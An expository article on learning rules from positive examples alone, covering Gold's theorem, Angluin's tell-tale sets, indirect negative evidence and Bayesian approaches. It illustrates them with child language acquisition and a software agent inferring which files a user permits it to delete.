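# Learning from positive examples alone and the no-negative-evidence problem

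## Why learning from permitted examples alone is hard

Learning from positive examples alone means working out a rule from cases that fall under it, without being told of any case that does not. A child learns a first language largely in this way, from sentences that people say. The same task arises when a classifier is trained with known members of a category but no confirmed non-members, or when a software agent must work out, from a few actions its user has approved, which other actions would be acceptable. The no-negative-evidence problem is that if the learner settles on a rule that is too broad, every later example will still fit it.

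These fields share a few terms. The target is the language, category or set of permitted actions that the learner has to learn. Positive evidence is an example known to belong to the target, such as a grammatical sentence or a permitted action. Negative evidence is information that something does not belong, such as a correction, a refusal or an example labelled as forbidden. The hypothesis class is the set of rules the learner can choose from, so no number of examples will lead it to a rule outside that set.

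### Too narrow and too broad

Suppose first that the learner's guess is too narrow, so it leaves out part of the target. If the examples eventually cover the whole target, one of the missing items will appear and contradict the guess, and the learner will have to widen it.

A learner overgeneralizes when its guess, H, contains the whole target, T, and other items besides. Every positive example comes from T, so it also agrees with H. Positive examples can show that a guess is too narrow, because they supply items in T that the guess leaves out. But only an item in H and outside T could show that H is too broad, and positive examples never include one.

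*Disentangling Statistical Preemption from Entrenchment in Language Models' Avoidance of Overgeneralization* (Wang, Shi and Misra, 2026) starts with two sentences of the kind a child learning English hears, "The water is boiling" and "Dad boiled some water". They suggest that a verb for what happens to something can also take whoever makes it happen as its subject. The child also hears "The baby laughed", and the same pattern would allow "Mom laughed the baby", which isn't English. If the child assumed that only "boil" worked both ways, they would soon hear "roll" or "break" used both ways and have to widen the rule. But if they assume that all such verbs work both ways, nothing they hear will contradict them, because the broad rule also allows "The baby laughed". Children do produce sentences like "Mom laughed the baby", and later they stop, without much explicit correction.

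The same reasoning applies to whole languages. In *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*, Johnson (2004) imagines a child who begins to acquire English plus some verb-first sentences such as "Kicked Mary the boy". Unless the child somehow learns that the extra sentences are not English, the child should end up speaking the larger language. Real children do not, and linguists call the problem of explaining how they avoid it the logical problem of language acquisition.

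An example can rule out one wrong rule without ruling out another that is too broad. Lasnik and Lidz (2016), in *The Argument from the Poverty of the Stimulus*, illustrate this with passives in which one noun phrase sits inside another. From "Everyone believes the owner of the dog to be hungry", English allows the passive "The owner of the dog is believed to be hungry" but not "The dog is believed the owner of to be hungry". A learner might consider a grammar that moves only the larger noun phrase, one that moves only the smaller, or one that moves either. Hearing the good passive refutes the second grammar but not the third. Telling the child that the bad passive is ungrammatical would refute the third, but parents do not tell children such things.

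MacWhinney (2004), in *A multiple process solution to the logical problem of language acquisition*, describes a learner who adds "-ed" to every verb, produces "goed", and without negative evidence keeps both "goed" and "went" permanently. Children hear "went" constantly, but this corrects "goed" only for a learner who already assumes that a verb has one past tense. That assumption is useful but fallible, since English has both "dreamed" and "dreamt". A positive example can therefore work as a correction when the learner already has a belief about how the target is organised. Much of the later argument about children is over which such beliefs they have.

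### Three deletions in a project folder

The same problem arises when a user shows a software agent, a program that carries out computer tasks on its own, three examples of permitted deletions. Each example removes a .tmp file from the folder /project/tmp. At least three different rules about what the agent may delete fit these examples.

| Rule | What the agent may delete | Files covered | Files wrongly covered if the user meant A | Permitted deletion that would refute the rule |
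|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | .tmp files in /project/tmp | 20 | 0 | any other file in /project |
| B | any file in /project/tmp | 100 | 80 | a file elsewhere in /project |
| C | any file in /project | 1,000 | 980 | only a file outside /project |

Every file that falls under rule A also falls under B, and every file under B also falls under C, so the three deletions fit all the rules equally.

If the user meant A and the agent adopts C, the agent treats 980 files as deletable that the user never gave it permission to delete. Further permitted examples can't correct this error, because even if the user demonstrates the deletion of all twenty .tmp files, every demonstration is consistent with C. If the user meant C and the agent adopts A, the agent wrongly treats the same 980 files as protected. It will decline to delete an old draft elsewhere in the project, but the first time the user demonstrates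 such a deletion, the agent can rule out A. An agent working under C may provoke a complaint when it deletes something the user wanted, but that complaint is negative evidence, and it comes only after the file has been deleted.

The difficulty depends on the hypothesis class. If the agent had to choose only between A and "any file in /downloads", a single example would settle the question, since no file falls under both. More generally, Johnson notes that a learner can easily master even an infinite class of languages if no two share a sentence. Learning becomes hard when one rule contains another, which is common in realistic classes. The three deletions are consistent with a rule wider than C, such as "any file on this computer", and with one narrower than A, such as "exactly these three files".

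An obvious policy is to pick the smallest rule that fits and widen it only when an example forces the change. Linguists call a version of this the Subset Principle, which Robert Berwick proposed in 1985. An agent that chose among A, B and C in this way would start at A, and positive examples could correct any mistake it made. But if the class also includes "exactly these three files", the smallest rule only lists what the user has already shown, and an agent that may delete only files already deleted is useless. A language learner faces the same difficulty. Yang (2015) points out in *Negative Knowledge from Positive Evidence* that a child who took every unheard form to be ungrammatical could never say anything new.

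Perfors, Tenenbaum and Wonnacott (2010), in *Variability, negative evidence, and the acquisition of verb argument constructions*, cite a large body of evidence that children overgeneralize verbs, and conclude that children do not solve the problem through strict conservatism. Perfors and colleagues say the child has to work out whether a pattern is ungrammatical or has simply not come up yet.

### What to do with uncovered cases

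The examples a learner sees never cover every case. In the office example, 997 of the 1,000 files in /project appear in no demonstration. Default-deny treats an uncovered case as forbidden, and default-allow treats it as permitted. Applied directly to the three deletions, default-deny protects all 997 files and default-allow exposes them all. Most learners generalize part of the way and apply a default to the rest, as an agent does if it infers rule A from the demonstrations and then refuses to touch the other 980 files.

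Designers of computer access controls have long advised default-deny, which means refusing any access that hasn't been explicitly permitted. One reason is another form of the same asymmetry. When a permission is too tight, it blocks somebody's legitimate work and that person complains, but one that is too loose may go unnoticed for years because ordinary users don't try to access things they have no reason to use. Default-deny also refuses many requests that would have been fine, and whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A child who says "Mom laughed the baby" has lost very little, while an agent that deletes the wrong folder may have destroyed somebody's work.

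Indirect negative evidence may offer a way out that needs neither a correction nor a fixed default. The learner treats the absence of an expected example as a sign that it does not belong. Perfors and colleagues trace the idea to the psychologist Martin Braine, who proposed in 1971 that if a form fails to occur in enough input, the learner may infer that it is probably ungrammatical. An absence counts for more when the example was more expected. In the transcripts of conversations between children and caregivers that Wang and colleagues used, "laugh" occurs 1,781 times as a verb and "sneeze" only 461 times, so a missing use of "laugh" should count for more than a missing use of "sneeze". For the office agent, it also matters what the user was doing. If the user tidies the whole of /project for months and only ever deletes .tmp files, the pattern starts to look deliberate. But if the user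 happened to spend one morning clearing out temporary files, the absence of other deletions reveals little about what the user would allow.

### How linguistics came to the problem

According to Watkins (1987), in *The Logical Problem of Language Acquisition*, Braine may have been the first to raise the difficulty about children, in a 1971 work. Braine also questioned theories that children learn grammar by forming and testing hypotheses. A child can discard a wrong hypothesis only on learning that it is wrong, and he doubted that parents supply that information. A 1970 study by Roger Brown and Camille Hanlon supported his doubt, finding that mothers' approval and disapproval did not correlate with whether the child's sentence was grammatical.

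In 1979 the linguist C. L. Baker asked how a person's early linguistic experience relates to that person's adult intuitions about sentences. He called this the projection problem (quoted in *Baker's Paradox I*, a 2014 blog post on child language). Baker separated "benign" errors such as "falled", for which the child hears a correct counterpart, from "embarrassing" errors that no positive example can expose. He proposed that children are born unable to form the rules that would produce embarrassing errors. *How do children avoid constructing an overly general grammar* (Bowerman, 1983) compared this view with data from children. Watkins quotes examples from Bowerman's later work on her own children, including "I said her no", at three years and one month, and "Don't say me that, or you'll make me cry", at two and a half. Watkins judged Baker's solution untenable on this evidence, which seems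 right at least about the claim that such errors never occur. The examples don't show how children stop making the errors, and that became the harder question.

Discussion of Gold's theorem, a mathematical result from 1967, often became mixed up with this debate. Many researchers took the theorem to show that children must be born with knowledge of grammar, but Johnson argues that it is logically quite distinct from the puzzle about over-broad guesses.

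### What different studies can show

The research that followed is of very different kinds, and much confusion comes from expecting one kind to provide what another does. A proof establishes what any learner can or cannot do under stated conditions, but not whether children or machines learn under those conditions. Johnson objects to the use of Gold's theorem in psychology because its definition of learning requires success on every possible sequence of examples, including bizarre ones that no child would encounter.

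Recordings of families show what children hear and which mistakes they make, but they provide much weaker evidence of what a child does with a correction. MacWhinney reprints an exchange from 1966 in which a mother repeatedly corrects "Nobody don't like me" and the child finally says "Nobody don't likes me". According to Watkins, a researcher who finds that parents react differently to errors would still need to show that children notice the difference, use it, and could not learn without it.

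Experiments on people can test a particular explanation by varying the sentences. In *A Semantics-Based Approach to the “no negative evidence” problem*, 72 participants, aged five to six, nine to ten, or adult, rated errors such as "The funny man giggled Bart". The errors differed in how directly the subject caused the giggling. Such experiments are limited because nobody has a record of everything a participant has heard since birth. As Wang and colleagues point out, researchers instead use word counts from public collections of text or speech. Experiments with invented languages avoid this problem because the experimenter controls every sentence, but the participants already speak at least one real language.

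Researchers can control the entire input to a language model, a program trained to predict text. Wang and colleagues removed chosen sentences from about 5 million utterances of talk between children and caregivers, trained small models on different versions of the data, and compared them. In this method, called controlled rearing, any consistent difference in the models' behaviour must come from what the researchers removed. Wang and colleagues warn that such results do not carry over directly to humans, but the results can show whether a learner of this sort can learn a restriction from a given kind of evidence.

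Measurements of deployed agents address the practical concern most directly. They record how often an agent overreaches, meaning that it takes an action its user did not authorize, whether or not harm follows. But outsiders seldom know which examples the agent learned from, so they usually can't determine the cause of overreach from its rate. The rate also applies only to one version of the agent on one set of tasks, and a new version may behave differently.

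## What Gold's theorem proves and what it does not

In *Language Identification in the Limit* (1967), E. Mark Gold wanted a precise model of what it means to be able to speak a language, partly to understand how children learn one and partly to work out how a machine could. His best-known result is that for some classes of languages, no policy lets a learner identify every language in the class from positive examples alone, even with unlimited time. This includes the policy of avoiding guesses that are too broad.

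### Languages, texts and learners

In Gold's model, a string is a finite sequence of symbols from a fixed, finite alphabet, and a language is any set of strings. Pinker (1979) explains in *Formal models of language learning* that the symbols for English could be words. The language would then be the set of word sequences that are English sentences.

A text for a language is an infinite sequence of its strings in which each string appears at least once. The strings can come in any order and repeat any number of times, and a text for a language of three strings must repeat at least one of them infinitely often. An informant is an infinite sequence of all the strings over the alphabet, each labeled as inside or outside the language.

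A learner is a function that takes the examples so far and returns a guess about which language they come from. Gold considered only learners that a computer could run. Johnson proves a version of the theorem that covers all learners, whether or not a computer could run them.

The learner identifies a language in the limit if, on every text for that language, it reaches the correct guess after finitely many examples and never changes it. It identifies a class if it does this for every language in the class. The learner's designer may know which languages the class contains, but not which of them the examples will come from.

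This standard sets no deadline, and the learner never has to know that it has finished. Pinker explains why Gold did not require a correct answer after a fixed number of examples. The sentence "the dog barks" could come from English, from the language of all three-word strings, or from a language that contains no other sentence. More sentences would rule out some candidates, but any finite sample is consistent with infinitely many languages. The standard is much stricter about the order of the examples, since the learner must succeed on every text, however strange.

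### The proof

Suppose a class contains an infinite chain of languages L1, L2, L3 and so on, where each language includes every string in the one before it and at least one more. Suppose the class also contains their union, L∞. Johnson calls this arrangement the Gold Property. No learner can identify a class that has it. For any proposed learner, the proof constructs a text on which that learner fails.

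1. Assume that some learner identifies every language in the class. An adversary who knows how this learner works will choose the examples.
2. The adversary begins a text for L1. Because the learner identifies L1, it must guess L1 after finitely many examples.
3. The adversary now switches to strings from L2. Everything shown so far also belongs to L2, so the sequence is still a legitimate beginning of a text for L2, and the learner must eventually guess L2.
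4. The adversary moves on to L3, then L4, and so on without end. To avoid leaving any string out, they put the strings of L∞ in a fixed order and, at stage n, show those among the first n that belong to Ln.
5. The whole sequence contains only strings from L∞ and eventually includes all of them, so it is a text for L∞. But on this text the learner guesses L1, then L2, then L3, and never settles. It therefore fails to identify L∞, which contradicts the assumption.

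A learner could avoid endlessly changing its mind by refusing, at some stage, to guess Ln. The adversary would then keep showing strings from Ln forever, and the learner would fail on Ln instead. The adversary is only a way of describing how the text is constructed. The theorem assumes that success means succeeding on every text, including this one, whether or not anyone is trying to mislead the learner.

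A small example uses languages made up of strings of the letter a. L1 contains only "a", L2 contains "a" and "aa", and Ln contains every string of one to n a's. L∞ contains every string of one or more a's. The table shows how three learners fail on this class.

| Learner's rule | A text that defeats it | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Guess the smallest language that fits | a, aa, aaa, aaaa and so on | The target is L∞, but the guess grows forever |
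| Guess the smallest language that fits, then L∞ after three different strings | a, aa, then aaa forever | The target is L3, but the learner stays at L∞ |
| Guess L∞ after each new longest string, then return to the smallest language that fits after 1,000 examples without a longer one | a 1,001 times, aa 1,001 times, aaa 1,001 times and so on | The target is L∞, but the learner keeps abandoning it |

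The rule with the 1,000-example wait uses indirect negative evidence, since it treats the prolonged absence of longer strings as a sign that the language has none. This works if the target is one of the finite languages, but it fails on L∞ because the adversary can delay each new string until the wait is over. A longer wait, or one that doubled each time, would also fail because the adversary could delay the strings for longer.

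Without L∞, the class would be easy to learn. If the target is Ln, its longest string must appear at some point, and from then on a learner that guesses the smallest language that fits the data will always be right. L∞ would also be easy on its own, since a learner could guess it every time. The difficulty arises only when the same learner must be able to learn L∞ and every language in the chain.

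### What labelled examples add

Gold then tested classes of languages that computer scientists already used, ranging from very simple to very complex. The table gives his results for texts in arbitrary order, as Johnson and Pinker report them.

| Class of languages | Identifiable from text? | Identifiable from an informant? |
|---|---|---|
| All finite languages | Yes | Yes |
| All finite languages and one infinite language | No | Yes |
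| Regular: a machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognise the strings | No | Yes |
| Context-free: grammar rules replace one symbol regardless of its neighbours | No | Yes |
| Context-sensitive: grammar rules may depend on the neighbours | No | Yes |
| Primitive recursive: a program can test any string using loops whose length it fixes in advance | No | Yes |
| Recursive: some program can test any string | No | No |
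| Recursively enumerable: some program can list the members | No | No |

Every class below the top row contains all the finite languages and at least one infinite language. Any such class has the Gold Property, because an adversary can build a chain of finite languages that grows towards the infinite one. Adding more languages can't make the class identifiable, because a learner that identified the larger class would also identify the smaller one.

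With an informant, the learner can use a method that Gold called identification by enumeration. The learner lists the possible languages and always guesses the first one that agrees with all the labels so far. If a wrong language comes before the target in the list, the learner will eventually discard it, because the two languages differ on at least one string and the informant will eventually present that string with its label. On a text, the method can get stuck on a wrong language that contains the whole target, because no example ever contradicts that guess. The method also needs a program that can produce the list and test strings against each language. No program can do this for exactly the recursive languages, and Gold's positive result for informants covers only smaller classes.

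For a class made of all finite languages and one infinite language, the learner needs at most one negative example from an informant. It can start by guessing the infinite language and keep that guess until an example rules it out. If the target is finite, some members of the infinite language lie outside the target, and the informant will eventually label one of them as a non-member, which rules out the infinite language. The learner can then guess the set of positive strings it has seen, as it would when learning a finite language from text. If the target is the infinite language, no such label arrives and the original guess is correct.

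A software agent might face a similar problem if its system keeps creating new files and its user either permits all deletions or has a finite list of deletable files in mind. A single refusal would show the agent that permission is not unlimited, and permitted examples could then teach it the list. But one refusal is enough only because just one of the possible rules is unlimited. If the user could have any of several broad rules in mind, the agent might need a separate counterexample to rule out each wrong one.

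### Tell-tale sets

The larger classes in Gold's table are all unlearnable from positive examples for the same reason, and that reason doesn't apply to many other classes, so the table doesn't show that positive examples are almost useless. In 1980 the computer scientist Dana Angluin showed that every language L in an identifiable class must have a tell-tale set, a finite set of strings from L such that no smaller language in the class contains them all. A "smaller" language here is one that contains some but not all of the strings in L, and no others.

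A tell-tale set makes it safe to guess a language L, because once all the set's strings have appeared, the target can't be a smaller language inside L. If L is wrong, the target must therefore contain a string outside L, and that string will eventually appear and rule L out. The learner can go through a list of the languages in the class and guess the first one that contains every example so far and whose tell-tale set has already appeared.

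Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles (2007), in *Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data*, also explain why a learnable class needs tell-tale sets. If a learner identifies L, there must be some finite sequence of strings from L after which it guesses L and no further string from L changes that guess. Otherwise an adversary could build a text for L on which the learner never settles on L. If the class also contained a proper subset of L that included every string in the sequence, a text for that subset could begin with the same sequence, and the learner would wrongly keep guessing L. The strings in the sequence therefore form a tell-tale set for L.

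The finite languages of a's satisfy the condition on their own, because the longest string in Ln is missing from L1 to Ln−1 and so is a tell-tale set by itself. Adding L∞ breaks the condition. Any finite set of strings from L∞ has a longest string, and if that string has k letters, Lk contains the whole set, so L∞ has no tell-tale set.

A class can satisfy the condition even if all its languages are infinite. Lange and colleagues give the example of the class of languages that each contain every string of a's except one. None of these languages lies inside another, so any one string from a language can serve as its tell-tale set. A learner can guess that the missing string is the shortest one it has not yet seen. Every string shorter than the missing one eventually appears, and from then on the guess is correct. The learner can identify the forbidden string from positive examples alone because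 it knows in advance that there is exactly one.

Every finite class also satisfies the condition. One can build a tell-tale set for any language in the class by picking, for each smaller language, a string of the larger one that the smaller one lacks. The three deletion rules in the office example form a finite class. For the rule that allows deleting any file in /project, a single permitted deletion of a draft in /project but outside /project/tmp is a tell-tale set, because neither narrower rule covers it. Gold's theorem therefore creates no difficulty for an agent choosing only among these three rules.

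A small change to a class can decide whether it is learnable. Angluin studied languages described by simple expressions that join letters and mark some parts as repeatable. If each repeatable part must occur at least once, a learner can identify the class from text. A string of three letters, for example, can then come only from an expression with at most three letters, which leaves finitely many possible languages. If repeatable parts may also be absent, and the alphabet has at least two letters, the class is no longer identifiable from text.

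*On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) notes that most collections of languages are not identifiable, and that Angluin's condition characterises exactly those that are. The condition requires tell-tale sets to exist. If the learner must run on a computer, a program must also be able to list the members of these sets, although it need not indicate when a list is complete. The paper contrasts identification with the easier task of producing new valid strings, which does not require the learner to name the language.

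### The Subset Principle

The Subset Principle, which Berwick and Kenneth Wexler both proposed, works on the finite languages of a's because the learner can always guess the smallest language that fits. In other classes there may be no smallest language to guess. For example, if a learner of the "every string except one" languages has seen only "aaa", the missing string could be "a" or "aa", and neither resulting language contains the other. The learner needs another rule to choose between them, but either choice is safe because a later example can refute it if it is wrong.

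Lange and Zeugmann constructed a class of languages that a computable learner can identify from text only if it sometimes guesses too broadly, a result described in a survey by Lange and colleagues. For each computer program, the class contains one infinite language. If the program eventually stops, the class also contains finite languages inside that infinite one, with sizes that depend on how long the program ran. To guess the infinite language without risking overgeneralization, the learner would need to know whether the program ever stops, which no algorithm can determine for every program.

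A learner that accepts the risk can guess the infinite language while it runs the program. If the program stops, the learner finds out which finite languages belong to the class and moves to the smallest one that fits. It thus abandons an over-broad guess that no example has contradicted, which people often argue a learner without negative evidence can never do. Positive examples can't refute such a guess, but the learner may still abandon it for another reason, such as further computation or a preference for a narrower rule.

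### Three ways out for children

Children apparently learn languages without correction, and Gold saw that this was hard to reconcile with his results. He suggested three explanations, each of which requires dropping one of the assumptions behind the negative result.

The class of possible human languages might be much narrower than the standard classes suggest. To be learnable from text, it would have to meet Angluin's condition that every language in the class has a tell-tale set, and nothing in the table rules this out. The context-free class fails on text because it contains every finite language as well as infinite ones. Pinker notes that human languages are infinite, because a speaker can always lengthen a sentence by adding "he insists that" to the front, so this reason does not apply to them. Pinker also assumes that all human languages fall within the context-sensitive class. Even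 if they do, a collection of languages inside an unlearnable class may be learnable.

Children might also receive negative evidence that researchers have failed to notice. If parents regularly reacted in a way that showed the child a sentence was wrong, the child's input would be closer to an informant than to a text. Researchers have to find out whether parents do this by observation, because it doesn't follow from the theorem either way.

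Gold's remaining suggestion was that the order of the examples might follow some restriction. He showed that if a sufficiently simple program generates the text, and the learner only has to name a program that lists the language's strings, then even the recursively enumerable languages become identifiable. The learner goes through programs that might be generating the sequence and discards any that predicts the wrong next string. This can rule out a program that would have listed the same string later, so the order supplies information that the set of strings does not. Johnson sees no interesting psychological interpretation of this result, which seems reasonable, because parents do not talk in a sequence that a child could predict exactly. But it shows how much the impossibility depends on allowing any order at all. Other restrictions, such as drawing the examples at random, change the problem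 in a different way.

### Common misreadings

In Gold's sense, only a class of languages can be unlearnable, and whether it is depends on how its languages overlap. Any single language is learnable, however complex, because a learner that always gives that language as its answer will identify it. The proof does not depend on the structure of any language, and the strings of a's have almost none. Many psychologists and linguists have nonetheless described the theorem as a result about complicated languages. Jeffrey Elman and colleagues wrote in 1996 that relative clauses have the kind of structure that may make a language unlearnable. Johnson quotes the anthropologist Terrence Deacon, who wrote in 1997 that, on Gold's argument, the hidden structure of grammar makes it unlearnable.

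Others have read the theorem as being about one particular, unsophisticated learner. Kathy Hirsh-Pasek and Roberta Golinkoff described Gold's learner as unbiased, and the philosopher Fiona Cowie objected that children do not test every logically possible grammar. Johnson suspects that they confused the theorem with identification by enumeration, a method Gold used in other proofs to show that certain classes can be learned. The theorem covers every learner, including those with poor memories, strong preferences or good guesses about what people usually say. A bias towards simple grammars may help a learner reach the right language sooner, but it can't make a class with the Gold Property identifiable.

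A related objection is that Gold's learner receives bare strings of words, while a child hears sentences in situations that help show what they mean. Johnson answers that a "string" in the model can include anything that symbols can describe, such as the speaker's tone, the setting and the meaning. This is correct but does not fully answer the objection, because including meanings changes the class of possible languages, and someone would have to show that the new class still contains a growing chain and its union. For instance, if every language in the class allowed only one form for each meaning, a language could not grow by adding a second form for a meaning it already expressed.

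Noam Chomsky worried that work in Gold's tradition treats languages as sets of sentences, whereas linguists want to explain the grammar in a speaker's mind. Different grammars can produce the same sentences while grouping the words differently. Johnson replies that this only makes the learner's task harder. To find the correct mental grammar, the learner must at least find one that produces the correct sentences, and the theorem shows that this is impossible for some classes of languages.

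The most common mistake is to treat the theorem as a mathematical version of the logical problem of language acquisition, the puzzle of how children avoid over-broad guesses. Johnson points out that indirect negative evidence could solve that puzzle. A child who expects to hear verb-first sentences and never does may decide that English lacks them. This strategy does not get around Gold's theorem, because a learner that uses it will fail on some text, like the learner that waits for 1,000 examples. Explicit negative examples solve the child's problem and also make many of Gold's classes identifiable.

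### From the theorem to innate grammar

The theorem became famous because many people thought it could help to settle an old dispute about the mind. Empiricists hold that children learn language with the same general abilities they use to learn that dogs like meat. Rationalists hold that children also need innate knowledge that is specific to language. Johnson reconstructs the rationalist argument from the theorem roughly as follows:

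1. If nothing restricts the languages a child can guess, then either children receive negative evidence or human languages are unlearnable.
2. Children do not receive negative evidence.
3. Human languages are learnable, since children learn them.
4. Something must therefore restrict the languages that children can guess.
5. Any such restriction must be innate.

Gold's theorem rules out one simple form of empiricism, the view that a child's learning method could identify every language that a computer could describe, from any text and without correction. No method can do this, including one that is statistical or prefers simple rules. Anyone who defends a general learning method therefore has to say which languages or which sequences of examples it would fail on.

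Empiricists have often replied that children do have indirect negative evidence. The philosopher Jesse Prinz proposed that children predict what adults will say and treat a failed prediction as evidence against the rule behind it. Johnson rejects this as an answer to the theorem, because the theorem also covers learners that work this way. Prinz's proposal may still describe how children learn from the speech they actually hear, even though it does not meet Gold's standard on every possible text.

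Johnson's main criticism is that the argument uses "learnable" in two senses, neither of which implies the other. For Gold, a class of languages is learnable if some learner eventually identifies each language in the class on every text for that language. When people observe that children learn their languages, they mean roughly that almost any normal child, in almost any normal environment, acquires the local language or something very close to it by about age five.

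Gold's definition of learning sets no deadline, but children learn a language in a limited time. Johnson cites an estimate by the psychologist James Morgan that a child acquires a language after about 4,280,000 sentences. If Gold's definition included any fixed deadline, even a class of two languages could become unlearnable. An adversary could present only sentences that both languages share until the deadline had passed, and the learner would have no basis for choosing between them. Children do not face this difficulty because no family talks to a child for years using only the sentences that English shares with some other possible language.

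The rationalist argument has a problem whichever sense it uses. In Gold's sense, the theorem supports the first premise, but observing children gives no reason to accept the third. Children's success in ordinary families doesn't show that they would succeed on every possible text, and it is easy to imagine texts on which they would fail. In the everyday sense, the third premise is plainly true, but the theorem no longer supports the first. Johnson compares this to Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which implies that no calculator can compute every truth of arithmetic. Calculator makers can ignore this limit because the problem cases never come up in normal use.

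A rationalist could answer that a child who succeeds only on normal speech must in effect assume something about what normal speech is like. That seems right. Pinker's point about "the dog barks" leads to a similar conclusion without Gold's theorem. Infinitely many grammars fit any finite sample, so a learner that prefers one must get the preference from somewhere other than the sample. But an assumption about how people talk is not knowledge of grammar, and the theorem gives no reason to think children are born with either.

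The last step of the argument is therefore the weakest. Johnson notes that nothing in Gold's model represents innateness, so the theorem can't show where a restriction comes from. It might be specific to language, or it might come from how people form concepts, what they want to say, or limited memory. Pinker mentions that limited memory could confine children to one of the standard classes of languages, but that alone would not be enough, since the regular languages need only a fixed amount of memory and are still not identifiable from text.

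## When the absence of an example counts as evidence

Gold's adversary can withhold a string for as long as it takes to mislead the learner. Ordinary speakers don't do this, and a form they use regularly will soon appear. If the examples are random draws from the target, the learner can work out how surprising it is that a string has not appeared.

Suppose a form would occur on average once in 1,000 sentences if the language allowed it. Each sentence would then have a 0.999 chance of lacking the form, so the chance that n independent sentences all lack it would be 0.999ⁿ. That is about 37% for 1,000 sentences and about 0.7% for 5,000. After 5,000 sentences without the form, a learner that initially thought there was a 50% chance that the language allowed it should lower that estimate to about 0.7%. A learner that started at 90% should lower its estimate to about 6%.

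The calculation depends on how often speakers would use the form if the language allowed it. If they would use it only once in a million sentences, the chance of missing it in 5,000 sentences is 99.5%, so its absence is almost no evidence that the language forbids it.

### Why random examples favour smaller rules

The same reasoning applies to whole rules. Under Bayes' rule, a learner's confidence in a hypothesis after seeing some data is proportional to its earlier confidence (the prior) multiplied by the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true (the likelihood):

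P(H | data) ∝ P(H) × P(data | H)

Suppose a rule H covers |H| items and each example is drawn independently from them, with every item equally likely. Each example then has probability 1/|H|, and a particular sequence of n examples has probability (1/|H|)ⁿ. If any example falls outside H, the probability is zero. When a smaller and a larger rule both cover all the examples, the smaller rule therefore gives them a higher probability, and the ratio between the two probabilities multiplies with each example. Psychologists call this the size principle.

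In the office example, rule A covers the 20 .tmp files in one folder, rule B all 100 files there, and rule C all 1,000 files in the project. The user's three deletions have a probability of 1 in 8,000 under A, 1 in a million under B and 1 in a billion under C. If the agent began with equal confidence in the three rules, it should now give A about 99%, B slightly under 1% and C less than 0.001%. The calculation allows the same file to be picked twice, but ruling that out barely changes these figures.

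An agent might instead start out strongly expecting permissions to be broad. In the table, its priors are 1% for A, 9% for B and 90% for C.

| Demonstrated deletions | Rule A | Rule B | Rule C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 9% | 90% |
| 1 | 22% | 39% | 39% |
| 2 | 72% | 26% | 3% |
| 3 | 93% | 7% | 0.07% |

All three deletions are consistent with rule C, but they would be an unlikely coincidence if it were true. A user choosing at random from all 1,000 files would have only an 8 in a million chance of picking three .tmp files from that one folder. A learner can therefore start with an over-broad rule and retreat from it using positive examples alone. The Subset Principle avoids the need to retreat by always starting with the narrowest rule that fits the examples.

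By itself, though, the size principle favours the useless rule "exactly these three files", which is smaller than A. The prior counteracts this. There are about 166 million ways to choose three files from 1,000, so even if the agent spread half of its initial confidence evenly over these lists, this list would start with a probability of about 3 in a billion. After the three deletions, A would still be more than a thousand times as probable as the list.

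### Where the examples come from

These results assume strong sampling, where the examples come from the target itself. Under weak sampling, the examples arise independently of the target and somebody then labels them. Suppose a program picks files from /project at random and asks the user whether the agent may delete each one. It happens to pick three .tmp files from /project/tmp, and the user says yes to all three.

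Under each of the rules, the program had the same chance of picking those files, and the user was certain to approve them. The likelihoods are equal, so the agent's probabilities do not change. An agent that began with 90% on rule C and 1% on rule A keeps those probabilities, whereas under strong sampling the same three files raised A to 93%. The coincidence that all three were .tmp files now comes from the program's choices, so it carries no information about the user's rule. The labels can still rule out any rule that disagrees with them.

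Real demonstrations seldom fit either description exactly. A user deletes files because they are in the way, and doesn't choose evenly from everything the agent would be allowed to delete. Suppose the agent thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that the user was clearing out temporary files that morning, and would have chosen among the same 20 files under any of the three rules. With the broad priors, the three deletions then raise A only from 1% to about 9%, and C keeps about 82%. A modest doubt about why the user chose those files removes most of the evidence, because clearing out temporary files would also explain the coincidence.

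An agent that wrongly assumes strong sampling will settle on a rule that is too narrow, which further demonstrations can correct. If it wrongly assumes weak sampling, it ignores a real pattern and leaves its rule as broad as its priors made it, and no example of a permitted deletion will correct that.

Language learners also have to assume something about how the sentences they hear were chosen. *Sampling Assumptions Affect Use of Indirect Negative Evidence in Language Learning* (Hsu and Griffiths, 2016) examines this for verbs. "Give" allows both "I gave her the hat" and "I gave the hat to her", while some similar verbs allow only one of the two patterns. The missing pattern is informative if a speaker could have used either one and always uses the other, but not if somebody else chose the sentences and the speaker only judged them.

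### Probabilistic grammars

The three deletion rules form a finite class, which a learner could identify even under Gold's conditions. Horning's doctoral thesis, *A Study of Grammatical Inference* (1969), proved that random draws also help with infinite classes, including some that Gold had shown to be unlearnable from text. It deals with probabilistic grammars, which attach a probability to each choice in building a sentence and therefore to each sentence. Horning considered only context-free grammars that give each sentence a single structure.

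Horning's learner works under these conditions:

- The candidate grammars form a list, possibly infinite, and the true grammar is on it.
- Each grammar has a known prior probability that a program can compute, and the list runs roughly from the more probable grammars to the less probable.
- The sentences are independent random draws from the true grammar.

After each sentence, the learner guesses the grammar with the highest product of prior and likelihood. It can do this without searching the whole infinite list. Once it has found one grammar that fits, it can ignore any other whose prior is lower than the first grammar's product, because a likelihood is never more than 1.

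Horning proved that the probability that the learner guesses anything other than the best grammar falls towards zero as the sample grows. If several grammars give every sentence the same probability, the best is the one with the highest prior. Random draws can still produce unlucky sequences, which Horning calls "perverse", but their total probability becomes as small as one likes. Gold's learner has to succeed on those sequences as well. Provided that the true grammar's prior is not zero, bad priors only delay the learner.

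One of Horning's examples shows how a probabilistic learner rejects a rule that allows everything. The sample has ten strings of a's and b's, among them "bb", "aba" and "bbaba", with 32 letters in all. A universal grammar allows every such string. A narrower grammar allows only strings with an even number of a's, which all ten have. The universal grammar is simpler, and Horning's prior makes it 256 times as probable at the start. But it has four options at each letter, while the narrower grammar has three, so each letter multiplies the odds in favour of the narrower one by 4/3. Over 32 letters that comes to a factor of almost 10,000, which makes the narrower grammar about 39 times as probable (Horning, using a rounded logarithm, gives 44).

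Horning thought the really strong assumption was that successive sentences are independent. He believed this was almost certainly true of photographs of particle tracks, which he wanted to describe with grammars, but at best an approximation for speech. He noted that the proof would also work without independence, as long as the relative frequency of each sentence converged to its true probability.

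### When the frequencies are unknown

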